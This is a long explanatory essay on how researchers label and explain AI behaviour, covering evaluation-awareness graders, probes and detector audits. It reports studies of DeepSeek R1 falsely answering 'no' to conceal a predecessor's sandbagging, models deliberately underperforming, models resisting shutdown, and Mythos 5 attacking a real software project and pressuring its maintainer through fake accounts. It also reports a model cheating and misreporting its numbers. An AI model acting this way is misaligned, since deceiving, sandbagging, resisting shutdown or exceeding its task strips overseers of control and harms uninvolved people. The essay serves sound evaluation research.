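Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, applied the same approach to a false statement that a model actually made. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note in which an earlier instance of itself explained that it had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to state on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

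R1 might have misunderstood the question as not covering the note. Aditya and Gerson therefore changed the note so that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, which gave R1 little reason to hide the tampering. R1 then answered "no" in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the note was relevant.

It was still unclear why R1 concealed the tampering. If its reason was an objection to weapons, it should have concealed the tampering about as often whoever was responsible. But when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead of R1 itself, R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates at most halved. R1 might have trusted its own notes more, but it expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was largely trying to be consistent with its earlier self,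 an explanation they had found by reading its reasoning.

The note also said that the earlier instance had answered "no", and ended with a hope that the reader would understand. Removing that last sentence lowered the rate considerably. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya warn against scenarios that give the model both a bad action and a justification for it, as this one seems to. The false "no" was not an error, but it may be weak evidence of what R1 would do without the suggestion.

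In another of their cases, a misunderstanding explained nearly all of the underperformance. According to a document R1 received, the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, and R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. After edits that clarified the user's intent, R1's rate fell to 4.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0%. The researchers are less confident about o3 because the edits changed several things at once and they could not read its full reasoning.

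### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. The models were solving maths problems when they were told that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed that the models had received conflicting instructions, which would explain the interference without the more obvious reading that they wanted to survive. The user had told them to finish the problems, and a shutdown would prevent that.

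They built a similar scenario and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a strict measure, under which anything except immediately going ahead with the request counted as non-compliance. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the user's instructions told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. In the remaining runs, its reasoning always mentioned a need to complete the task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then made three changes for which the two explanations predict different results:

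| Change | If instructions conflict | If the model has a strong survival drive | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The instructions say that shutdown takes priority over everything else | Full compliance | Some resistance remains | Full compliance |
| They also say that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | Full compliance | More resistance | Full compliance |
| The shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | Full compliance | Some resistance remains | Full compliance |

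Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of each version, which puts its true rate of non-compliance below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

The third change is perhaps the most informative because it only removes the conflict, whereas the first two add a forceful order that a model might obey despite a preference for staying on. The clearer instructions also fixed a misunderstanding. Gemini had sometimes made no request, mistaking this for the way to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure had counted those runs as non-compliance.

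Palisade had tested clearer instructions of its own, which reduced resistance but did not always end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own scenario and also found it less effective, so at least part of the difference came from the wording. TRT World (2025) reported that in further results Palisade published in October 2025, Grok 4 and o3 still resisted under instructions meant to remove the ambiguity. According to ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive*, Palisade offered three possible explanations: survival behaviour, ambiguous instructions and the final stages of the models' training. Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again.

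That last result seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's second change, which raised the stakes and had no effect. Both results could be true if the stakes matter only when the instructions leave some room for interpretation. Even then, the effect could come from a weak preference for survival or from the goal of finishing the task, since a model that will never run again can't finish it later.

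*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2026 Palisade study of thirteen models. Without special instructions, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply with a shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt added that shutdown mattered even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction.

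Ambiguity alone does not explain that 67% well, since the prompt had addressed the conflict directly. A strong tendency to finish tasks fits better, and Palisade's researchers have since agreed that this tendency, rather than a general wish to survive, accounts for much of the behaviour. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, in one task where nobody would have been harmed.

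The two groups therefore disagree less about the cause than the headlines suggested, and their remaining disagreement is about what the cause means. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that infers a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, and that an explicit order merely outweighs this reasoning. A co-author of the post replied that reasoning about a single assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency to stay in operation, and that the scenario gives no extra evidence of that tendency.

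### When the procedure fails

The commenter's view and the author's predict the same results for every version of the shutdown scenario that Google DeepMind ran. Both predict resistance when the task is unfinished and the order unclear, and compliance otherwise, so more runs of these versions would not favour either view. Separating them would take a different scenario, such as one in which staying in operation doesn't help with any assigned task and no instruction mentions shutdown.

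The procedure also assumes that the true explanation is on the list. In the lamp example, the paragraph about the commission might also have said that a delivery was due that morning. The agent may then have honestly believed that the lamp was back in stock, and deleting the paragraph would have removed that belief along with the commission. If this explanation has a prior probability of 0.2, with the other three scaled down to make room, and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of deception after both tests is 0.27 instead of 0.40. An investigator who never thought of the delivery has in effect given this explanation a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

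A test that changes one thing at a time can miss an explanation even when it is on the list, because other causes can produce the same behaviour. Aditya and Gerson studied why the model Kimi K2.5 often warned investors that a company's product was being used for surveillance in Myanmar. Changing the client's country from Myanmar to Sweden hardly affected how often the model warned them (65% against 59%). After the researchers removed most of the model's other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

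*Model Incrimination* deals with the lack of ground truth by requiring several independent experiments to support the same conclusion. This guards against a flaw in any one experiment, but not against an explanation that nobody has considered. It also works better for showing that a motive is present than that it is absent. The researchers tried to establish that Kimi K2 Thinking did not believe it was going against the user's wishes when it took shortcuts. They found no sign of such a belief, but they could not be confident it was absent because too many other factors could have hidden it.

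## Labels saying that a model knows it is being tested

The shutdown scenarios were artificial, and a model that recognises this may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Developers therefore also label traces for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model believes it is being tested. Researchers who run a test know the setting is artificial because they built it, but they have no ground truth about what the model believes the setting to be.

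### A grader that has to quote its evidence

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, used this label in 2025 on traces from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another language model reasoned about each trace, copied out any passage showing that Sonnet knew it was being tested, and then gave a verdict. The quotations let a person check a flag quickly.

A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the trace, but someone still has to judge whether it expresses awareness. Asking for quotations can also make a grader flag too much, as Yang and colleagues found with some kinds of misbehaviour.

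Apollo's researchers compared the grader's verdicts with a few human labels and looked over the traces it flagged. From these quick checks, they estimated a false positive rate below 1% in scenarios where a model could act against its developers. Reading flagged traces reveals false positives but not the traces the grader missed, so any estimate of recall depended on the few human-labelled traces.

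The same grader prompt produced many false positives in another scenario. Apollo told models that they were taking a knowledge test, and let them find a document saying the developers would remove some of that knowledge if they scored too high. Mentioning the knowledge test showed only that a model had understood its instructions. The label was meant for models that suspected a hidden test of whether they would underperform on purpose, so Apollo wrote a separate prompt that explained the difference.

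Models that wrote no chain of thought mentioned an evaluation in at most 1% of traces. Apollo could not tell whether they were unaware of being tested or just didn't mention it. It also showed models their own traces and asked why the interaction had taken place. GPT-4.5 recognised an alignment evaluation less often when the trace was in JSON than in XML, and an older Claude model did the opposite. A model's belief about the scenario shouldn't depend on the file format, so these answers are a noisy measure of that belief.

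### Awareness that never reaches the text

Suppose a model writes unusually careful code because it takes a task to be a test. Its reasoning may include "this looks like an evaluation". It may instead include a remark that the code should "demonstrate best practices", which results from recognising the test but doesn't mention it. Or the reasoning may contain nothing relevant, and only the code is different.

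A grader that looks for explicit statements catches only models that mention the evaluation. If its instructions also count phrases like "best practices", it will catch more models that know they are being tested, but it will also flag models that are just being careful. Researchers can instead use probes to look for awareness in a model's activations. In Anthropic's audit of a Claude Mythos model, probes found signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns, and the model did not mention being tested in most of those turns. But validating a probe requires labelled examples of aware and unaware models.

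### A coding habit as a marker

One way to get such examples is to give a model a visible habit that should appear only when it thinks it is being tested. A researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used this method in 2026 with a version of Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B. Other researchers had trained this version on invented documents claiming that evaluators prefer professional Python code with type hints and that ordinary users prefer simpler code. A type hint is an optional note about what kind of value something holds, such as `age: int` for a whole number.

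The habit provides a reference label by construction, and a program can find type hints without judging the model's reasoning. The researcher gave the model coding questions with prompts stating either that it was being evaluated or that it was deployed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

| Model | Type hints when told of an evaluation | Type hints when told of a deployment |
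| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the training | 11–12% | 11–12% |
| After the training, with reasoning | about 70% | 12% |
| After the training, told not to reason | about 25% | about 11% |

The model used type hints more often under evaluation, whether it reasoned first or answered immediately. When it reasoned, statements that it was being tested accompanied the entire increase. When it answered immediately, it made almost no such statements, so a grader would have found almost no awareness in those answers.

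The habit is better evidence about a group of responses than about any single one. Guan and colleagues' formula for the smallest share of answers that a hint can have caused also works here. With reasoning, announcing an evaluation caused at least (70 − 12) / 70, or 83%, of the type hints. Without reasoning, the figure is (25 − 11) / 25, or 56%, so up to 44% of those type hints may have had other causes. A missing type hint is also weak evidence, since 30% of the responses with reasoning had none even though the prompt announced an evaluation.

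The finding that the model states nearly all its awareness when it reasons is less certain than it appears. Suppose, as an invented example, that 75 of 100 responses mention the evaluation. At the ordinary rate of 12%, we would expect type hints in 3 of the other 25. But the comparison treats type hints without a mention as excess only beyond the first 12, so it could miss as many as 9 cases of silent awareness.

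The researcher also took responses that mentioned the evaluation and regenerated each one up to 20 times, until the grader found no mention. If the model used type hints only because it had written about the evaluation, the share of responses with type hints should have dropped to about 10%. Instead, about half of the new responses had them. The prompt still announced the evaluation, so the model had that information even when its regenerated reasoning didn't mention it.

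Repeated attempts also select for responses that the grader misjudges. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attempts mention the evaluation and the grader misses one mention in 20. It passes the 100 attempts without a mention and 45 with one, so 31% of the responses that pass still mention the evaluation. The true effect of removing the mention may therefore be larger than the measured effect.

### What else could trigger the habit

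The marker works only if nothing besides the model's belief that it is being evaluated makes it add type hints more often. The original model used type hints equally often with both prompts, which rules out one other cause, that the evaluation prompt itself encourages them.

The training may still have tied the habit to the prompt's wording. The evaluation prompt asked the model to "showcase" its abilities, while the deployment prompt was a casual remark about its release. Because the documents linked type hints with professional code, a formal tone might be enough to trigger the hints. The habit would then be a conditioned reflex, like the wrong answers that researchers trained a model to give to anyone called Alice.

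Some of the results fit this explanation. The researcher chose the two prompts that gave the largest difference, and most of the other wordings had a much smaller effect, although they announced the evaluation just as plainly. A belief shouldn't depend much on which sentence conveys it. But the effect may also have varied because the model learned the habit imperfectly and applied it unreliably.

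Four prompts could separate these explanations by announcing either an evaluation or a deployment, in either a formal or a casual tone. If the model's use of type hints changes with the tone, type hints are not a valid marker of its belief. Even if it changes with the announcement, other models may state their awareness at a different rate, because the invented documents could have made this model more inclined to mention evaluations.

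### The same prompts with and without a stated suspicion

A correct awareness label may still not explain what the model did. Another group of researchers tested this in 2026 on eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions, and made three comparisons:

- They ran each prompt ten times and compared the answers whose reasoning happened to mention an evaluation with those whose reasoning did not.
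- They inserted a sentence about being evaluated, either at the start of the reasoning or about a third of the way through. The control was a sentence in which the model reflected on its own thinking but did not mention evaluation.
- They cut the reasoning just before the first mention of an evaluation and regenerated the rest until it contained no mention. For the control, they cut it just after that mention.

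They measured the change in the answers with Cohen's ω. In its usual form, it is

ω = √( Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ )

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i with and without the stated awareness. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Dividing by qᵢ gives more weight to changes in rare answers. A change of 3 percentage points gives an ω of 0.06 if two answers were equally common, but 0.30 if one of them rose from 1% to 4%.

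Inserting the sentence a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω of at most 0.06), and removing natural mentions had a small effect (at most 0.12). In the comparison without editing, shares changed by at most 3.7 percentage points, mostly on safety. These small changes gave an ω of up to 0.31, probably because harmful answers were rare. On the alignment benchmark, no model's answers changed noticeably in any comparison.

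A sentence at the start of the reasoning had more influence. On political questions, it raised the share of noncommittal answers by 11.3 points (ω of 0.27). The same sentence placed a third of the way through gave an ω of 0.01. The researchers suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the evaluation afterwards.

Some individual effects were larger than these averages. GPT-OSS-120b's political answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models became more noncommittal, so the changes partly cancelled out. The models also gave few unsafe or misaligned answers to begin with, so awareness could not have improved their behaviour much.

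The most serious limitation is that the researchers directly changed only a sentence, and the model's belief could remain without it. After they removed the sentence, many models kept returning to the subject of evaluation, often until the researchers reached their limit of 20 attempts. In the type-hint experiment, half of the responses kept the habit after the statement was removed. We would therefore expect removing the statement to have a small effect even if the belief strongly influenced the answer.

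### What the model thinks the test is for

Other experiments have found larger effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

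The disagreement may partly come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was right or wrong. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A grader that records only whether a model suspects a test would miss whether the model has the test's purpose right.

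It may also explain a result from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding one line to a prompt cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, so it revealed both the test and its purpose. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

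In that study, peralice skimmed the traces of runs that a grader had marked as cheating and nearly blamed the grader by mistake, because the model's explanations looked so honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had reported.

### An attack that continued after the model learned its target was real

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in a simulated network. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project outside the exercise and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, whom it described as simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI had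 deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

The model's own words suggest that it attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the test. If so, learning that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this prediction without access to the real internet. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of its earlier steps. To the summary from just before the attack, the researchers added up to 16 statements that said or implied that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the same situation.

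With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above about 88% at 95% confidence. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. The model could therefore act on what the summary contained, but the information that the target was real did not stop it from continuing the attack.

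This is strong evidence against a misunderstanding that accurate information would correct. It does not show what the model believed during the attack, because its answers to direct questions came from separate runs. When the researchers asked after every turn of the 16-edit runs, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the run went on, so it could have formed the false belief while working.

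Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026, treated the date 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment. It used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. If this account is right, a grader could correctly report that the model called its target simulated, but anyone who took that statement as the reason for the attack would be misled.

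Five other models also continued attacks that, according to their own outputs, would harm a real person. The contradiction depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in Mythos 5 and two other models.

### Rates of stated awareness in late 2026

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 2% of traces. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment in 45% of answers. The 2% figure leaves out any awareness the model didn't put into words, and the 45% figure may include suspicions that the question prompted. Asking the same question about traces from ordinary use would show how often the question produces false alarms.

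Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among later Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these models also mentioned alignment testing far more often, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting a test of its alignment. In 89% of traces, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. A model that expects an alignment test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas one that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt. A single label for "aware of being tested" would combine these suspicions, even though they can distort a result in opposite directions.

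Models also sometimes suspect that they are in a simulation during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has stated that it is in a simulation.

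## Detectors that label what an agent did with a faulty calculator

Labels for what an agent did should be easier to check than labels for what it thought, because a log can record every number a calculator returns but not whether a model believes its target is real. Adeniji and colleagues tested this with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. Their detector treats a repeated calculator entry as a re-check.

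Their agents solved school-level word problems. The researchers told the agents to use the calculator for arithmetic but did not mention that it could be wrong. On each call, a program had a 15% chance of replacing the result with a plausible wrong value. It changed whole numbers by 1 or 2 or swapped two neighbouring digits, and shifted other numbers by 5%. The program logged both the true value and the returned value, and the researchers replayed the recorded calls to confirm that the log was right. They ran a pilot with six models on 30 problems each (180 traces), then a larger study with eight models on 500 problems, with two runs per problem.

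### One wrong value and the labels it received

In one pilot trace, Claude Opus 4.8 entered 2 × 3 and the calculator returned 5. The model's next thought used 6. It did not run the calculation again or remark on the wrong result, and its final answer was right. These rules turn such a trace into labels:

| Label | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | The number after the last "FINAL ANSWER:" matches the answer key. |
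| Re-checked | The agent enters an expression that it already entered in an earlier step. |
| Claimed a check | The agent repeats no expression, but its text contains a phrase such as "double-check". |
| Used | Within 30 steps, the wrong value reaches the answer or appears without the true value. |
| Replaced | The true value appears within 30 steps, and the "used" rule does not apply. |
| Inconclusive | Neither value appears again. |
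| Quiet replacement | The agent replaced the value without repeating the call, and its next two thoughts contain none of 19 phrases that signal a noticed error. |

The detectors label the trace as correct, as replaced and as a quiet replacement, but not as re-checked. All four results follow the rules. Someone who used re-checks to measure care would still conclude that the model had accepted the calculator's result, when it had used a different number.

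Even "quiet replacement" could describe two different behaviours. Claude may have noticed that the calculator's answer of 5 was wrong, or it may have worked out 2 × 3 itself and never taken in the calculator's answer. It checked the answer only in the first case, but the trace looks the same in both.

Quiet replacement was common in the larger study. In this table, the first two columns of figures leave out the inconclusive cases:

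| Model | Wrong value used | Quietly replaced | Traces with a re-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 57% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 42% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2% | 10% | 28% |

Llama carried the wrong value forward in 63% of cases and Mistral in only 10%, but a ranking by re-checks would put them together at the bottom.

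Comparing the accuracy of traces with and without faults can overstate how much the faults hurt. Every call had its own chance of a fault, so agents that made more calls got more faults, and an agent that makes many calls is often stuck. For Nemotron, traces with a fault were about 26 percentage points less accurate than traces without one. When Adeniji and colleagues instead compared traces by whether the first call was faulty, which depends only on chance, the gap shrank to 8.4 points.

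### Seven ways for a label to mislead

The researchers sorted the problems they found into seven classes:

| Class | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Blind spot in the rule | The re-check rule cannot register a quiet replacement. |
| Lost answer | Llama left out the answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry traces, though 17 of them stated the right value. |
| Inapplicable question | In the pilot, the rule for used and replaced values could not decide 12 of gpt-oss-20b's 17 faults. |
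| Sensitivity to format | The program read "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, and so missed that the agent had reused a wrong 142. |
| Untested component | The software serving gpt-oss-20b returned some of its tool calls as plain text, which ended the run. |
| Unstable rate | Two identical runs of gpt-oss-20b differed in correctness on 8% of questions. |
| Censoring (a run stops early) | Nemotron was right in 83.1% of all traces but in 95.3% of those that reached an answer. |

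Only some of these are faults in a detector. The untested component had the largest effect. Counting the broken runs as failures would put gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on fault-free chemistry questions at 52%, compared with 97% on the runs that the software handled properly.

Changing a rule can also change the results even when the agents' behaviour stays the same. After the first round of human review, the researchers extended the rule for labelling values as used or replaced to cover longer expressions and values restated in text. On the same pilot traces, the number of faults labelled inconclusive fell from 12 of 17 to 2 for gpt-oss-20b, and from 56 of 155 to 6 for Nemotron.

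### The same calculator in a chemistry task

A model can do simple arithmetic without a calculator. To see what happens when a model needs its tools, Adeniji and colleagues gave five of the models chemistry questions and three tools: a search for molecules, a lookup for properties such as energies, and the same calculator. Each call again had a 15% chance of a fault.

| Five models combined | Arithmetic | Chemistry |
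| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the calculator's wrong result | 11% (184 of 1,702) | 63% (164 of 260) |
| Re-ran the faulty calculation | 42% (774 of 1,835) | 0% (0 of 278) |

In the chemistry task, the agents stopped re-checking completely. The numbers were harder, such as −46.2465, and most of the faults were shifts of 5% instead of 1 or 2, so the researchers claim only the direction of the effect and not its size. The direction is enough to show that a re-check rate measured on easy sums does not describe a general trait of a model.

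Agents trusted looked-up values even more. They used a wrong value in 681 of 702 cases and repeated the lookup after only 2 of 718 faults. Adeniji and colleagues call this a structural limit, because an agent has nothing to compare a looked-up energy with. That seems too generous, since each call had its own chance of a fault, so repeating a lookup would usually have returned the true value and exposed the error. However, the agents had no warning that would have prompted them to try.

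Wrong search results did less harm because agents often skipped the search result and gave the molecule's name directly to the lookup, avoiding the fault without noticing it. A low rate of using wrong values is therefore weak evidence that an agent detects them.

### An audit by one of the authors

One author checked the labels by reading 90 of the 180 pilot traces. The author chose traces using the detectors' flags, then added others, including some without faults, to cover every kind of behaviour. The author could see the automatic labels throughout, and for 67 traces confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately.

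| Label | Author agreed with the rule | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer correct | 67 of 67 | 1.00 |
| Recovered from a fault | 19 of 19 | 1.00 |
| Fault mattered to the answer | 18 of 18 | undefined |
| Verified | 67 of 81 (82.7%) | 0.29 |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. All 67 agreements on correctness came from the one-step confirmations. The rules for recovery and relevance had been revised based on this same review, and before the revision the relevance rule had agreed with the author on only 14 of 18 traces. Verification also had 67 agreements, which suggests that they too came from one-step confirmations. If so, the author disagreed with the rule every time the author answered the verification question separately.

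The counts behind the figures for "verified" show why kappa is so much lower than 82.7%:

| | Author: verified | Author: did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule: re-checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Rule: no re-check | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

A rule that never reported a re-check would have agreed with the author on 75 of 81 traces (93%), more than the real rule did. The real rule's specificity is 63 of 75 (84%), but its precision is only 4 of 16 (25%). Its recall is 4 of 6, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 96% because there are so few positives. These figures describe the traces the author picked and may not hold for the other half of the pilot.

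All 12 false positives occurred because the rule counts any repeated call as a check. In some, the agent was stuck in a loop, and in others it entered the same expression twice within one step of reasoning. In a third group, the agent repeated the call and adopted the corrected value without acknowledging the error. The author did not count this as verification, though another reader reasonably might. In the two cases the rule missed, the agent explained why a result was wrong but did not recompute it.

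Ten of the 14 disagreements involved Nemotron, the model most prone to loops. Nemotron also had the highest re-check rate in the larger study, so someone reading a table of re-check rates could mistake it for the most careful model.

### Two blind readers and the word "verified"

To remove the most obvious sources of bias, Adeniji and colleagues then gave 40 randomly drawn pilot traces to two annotators who saw neither the automatic labels nor the author's. The annotators also judged 60 individual faults from the larger study.

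| Question | The two annotators agreed | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the final answer correct? | 40 of 40 | 1.00 |
| Did the agent recover from a fault? | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Did the agent verify? | 30 of 40 | 0.29 |
| Which value did the agent carry forward? | 32 of 35 | not given |
| Was this a quiet replacement? | 24 of 42 | 0.17 |

On verification, the annotators agreed with each other no better than the rule's labels had agreed with the author's. One annotator's kappa with the rule was 0.28 and the other's was −0.18, slightly worse than chance. The sample is small, so these values are imprecise, but the same two annotators, reading the same traces, had no trouble deciding whether an answer was right or which number the agent used next.

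The rule alone therefore can't explain the low kappa in the first audit. If two careful readers disagree this much, no rule could match both of them. A third reader could break the ties and produce a single set of labels, but that wouldn't settle what "verified" means. The word implies both an action and a purpose, and the trace doesn't record the purpose.

Researchers could instead report whether the agent repeated the call, recomputed the value another way, stated that the result was wrong, or went on to use the true value. Readers could check each of these in the trace, though none of them means that the agent was careful.

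A rule's name can hide the same gap in other settings. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) studied agents that extract values from electronic component datasheets. One of their rules flags an agent for skipping verification if it never used text search or table extraction, so an agent that uses those tools on the wrong document passes. When Ye and Lin secretly swapped the datasheet or returned empty content, 8 of 100 runs still gave an answer. All 8 answers were wrong, and the rule was not built to flag such runs.

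### Reviewing only the disputed cases

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, found that they had biased their audit of a classifier by rechecking the cases where it disagreed with an annotator. They study the software that turns a model's text into tool calls, which can drop a call the model wrote if it expects a different format. To count these lost calls, they ran a pattern-matching classifier over the models' raw text, and an annotator labelled 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's labels.

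The annotator and the classifier disagreed on 13 outputs. The researchers sent only those 13 for a second review, which reversed 10 of the annotator's labels. Agreement rose from 86.7% to 96.9%, and kappa from 0.71 to 0.94.

All 10 reversals favoured the classifier. No other result was possible, because changing a yes-or-no label that disagrees with the classifier makes it agree. Only changes to the 85 labels that already agreed could have lowered the score, and nobody rechecked those.

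This procedure can make meaningless labels look reliable. Suppose a classifier and a reader each label 100 cases by tossing a coin. They agree on about 50. A reviewer then settles the other 50 by tossing a coin too, which changes about 25 of the reader's labels to match the classifier's. Agreement rises to about 75%, and kappa rises from about 0 to about 0.5.

Many of Wang and Sang's reversals were probably right. In 11 cases, the annotator had apparently mistaken a block of code for the model's answer and stopped reading before the tool call. In another case, the annotator's copy of the output was cut off before the relevant passage. Even so, the new kappa from the second review can't be used to measure reliability.

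Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates diagnostic tests in the United States, advises against reporting results revised in this way, because the revision assumes that two methods are right whenever they agree. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disputed cases alone. Investigators must also use a real reference standard to check at least some of the cases on which the methods agree.

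Wang and Sang repaired their audit by giving a second annotator the full text of the same 98 outputs and setting the rule for disputes in advance. If the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree on an output, it went to a third person, who saw nobody's labels. The third person judged 15 outputs and decided against the classifier on 6. The estimated precision of the classifier's clearest category was then 90%, compared with 95% after the one-sided review and 97.5% by the second annotator's labels alone. The remaining weakness is that nobody did what the FDA's advice would require and re-examined a sample of the 83 unanimous outputs.

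The two annotators' kappa for whether an output contained a tool call was 0.74 overall but 0.97 on the 62 outputs for which both had seen identical text. Readers can evidently agree on this label when they see the same text, so some of the overall disagreement came from differences in what they were shown. No such difference explains the kappa of 0.29 for "verified".

### How many unflagged traces to read

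A detector's recall depends on how many cases it missed. Any missed cases are among the unflagged traces, and if they are rare, a reviewer has to read many of those traces to rule them out.

Suppose that a detector flags 200 of 10,000 traces and that readers confirm 160 of the flags. They then read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged traces, chosen at random, and find no missed case. If the true share of missed cases is p, the chance of finding none in n readings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

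p ≈ 3 / n

For 300 readings, p is 1%, so as many as 98 of the 9,800 could be missed cases. Recall could then be as low as 160 / (160 + 98), or 62%, even though the readers found no misses.

| Unflagged traces read, with no miss found | Misses still possible | Lowest recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 294 | 35% |
| 300 | 98 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 84% |
| 3,500 | 8 | 95% |

Supporting a claim of 95% recall therefore takes about 3,500 readings with no misses. The formula slightly overestimates the number when the sample is a large part of the pool, and an exact calculation gives about 2,800. If the readers had found one miss in their 300 readings, the best estimate of recall would be 83%, but recall could be as low as 51%.

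Specificity does not reveal the problem. With 40 false flags among roughly 9,840 negatives, it is 99.6% even though one flag in five is wrong, and it stays at 99.6% whether the detector missed no cases or 98.

These limits also assume that readers recognise every missed case they see. If they overlook 30%, the 98 possible misses become 140 and the lowest recall falls to 53%.

The traces must also be independent. Ye and Lin's two rules flagged none of 207 sound runs, which would put the false positive rate below 1.4% if the runs were independent. But the runs repeated the same 25 datasheet claims on three models. Counting each combination of claim and model once raises the upper limit to 4.0%, and counting each claim once raises it to about 11%.

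Adeniji and colleagues sampled unflagged cases to estimate recall for quiet replacement. They drew 30 of the 1,020 faults that the rule had flagged and 30 of the 2,148 that it had not. One annotator reached a decision on 47 of the 60, confirming 20 of 23 flagged cases and finding 10 misses among 24 unflagged ones. In the sample alone, recall is 20 of 30, or 67%. But each unflagged case stands for about twice as many others, so the two groups need separate weights:

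- flagged cases that are correct: 1,020 × 20/23 ≈ 887
- missed cases: 2,148 × 10/24 = 895
- recall: 887 / (887 + 895) ≈ 50%

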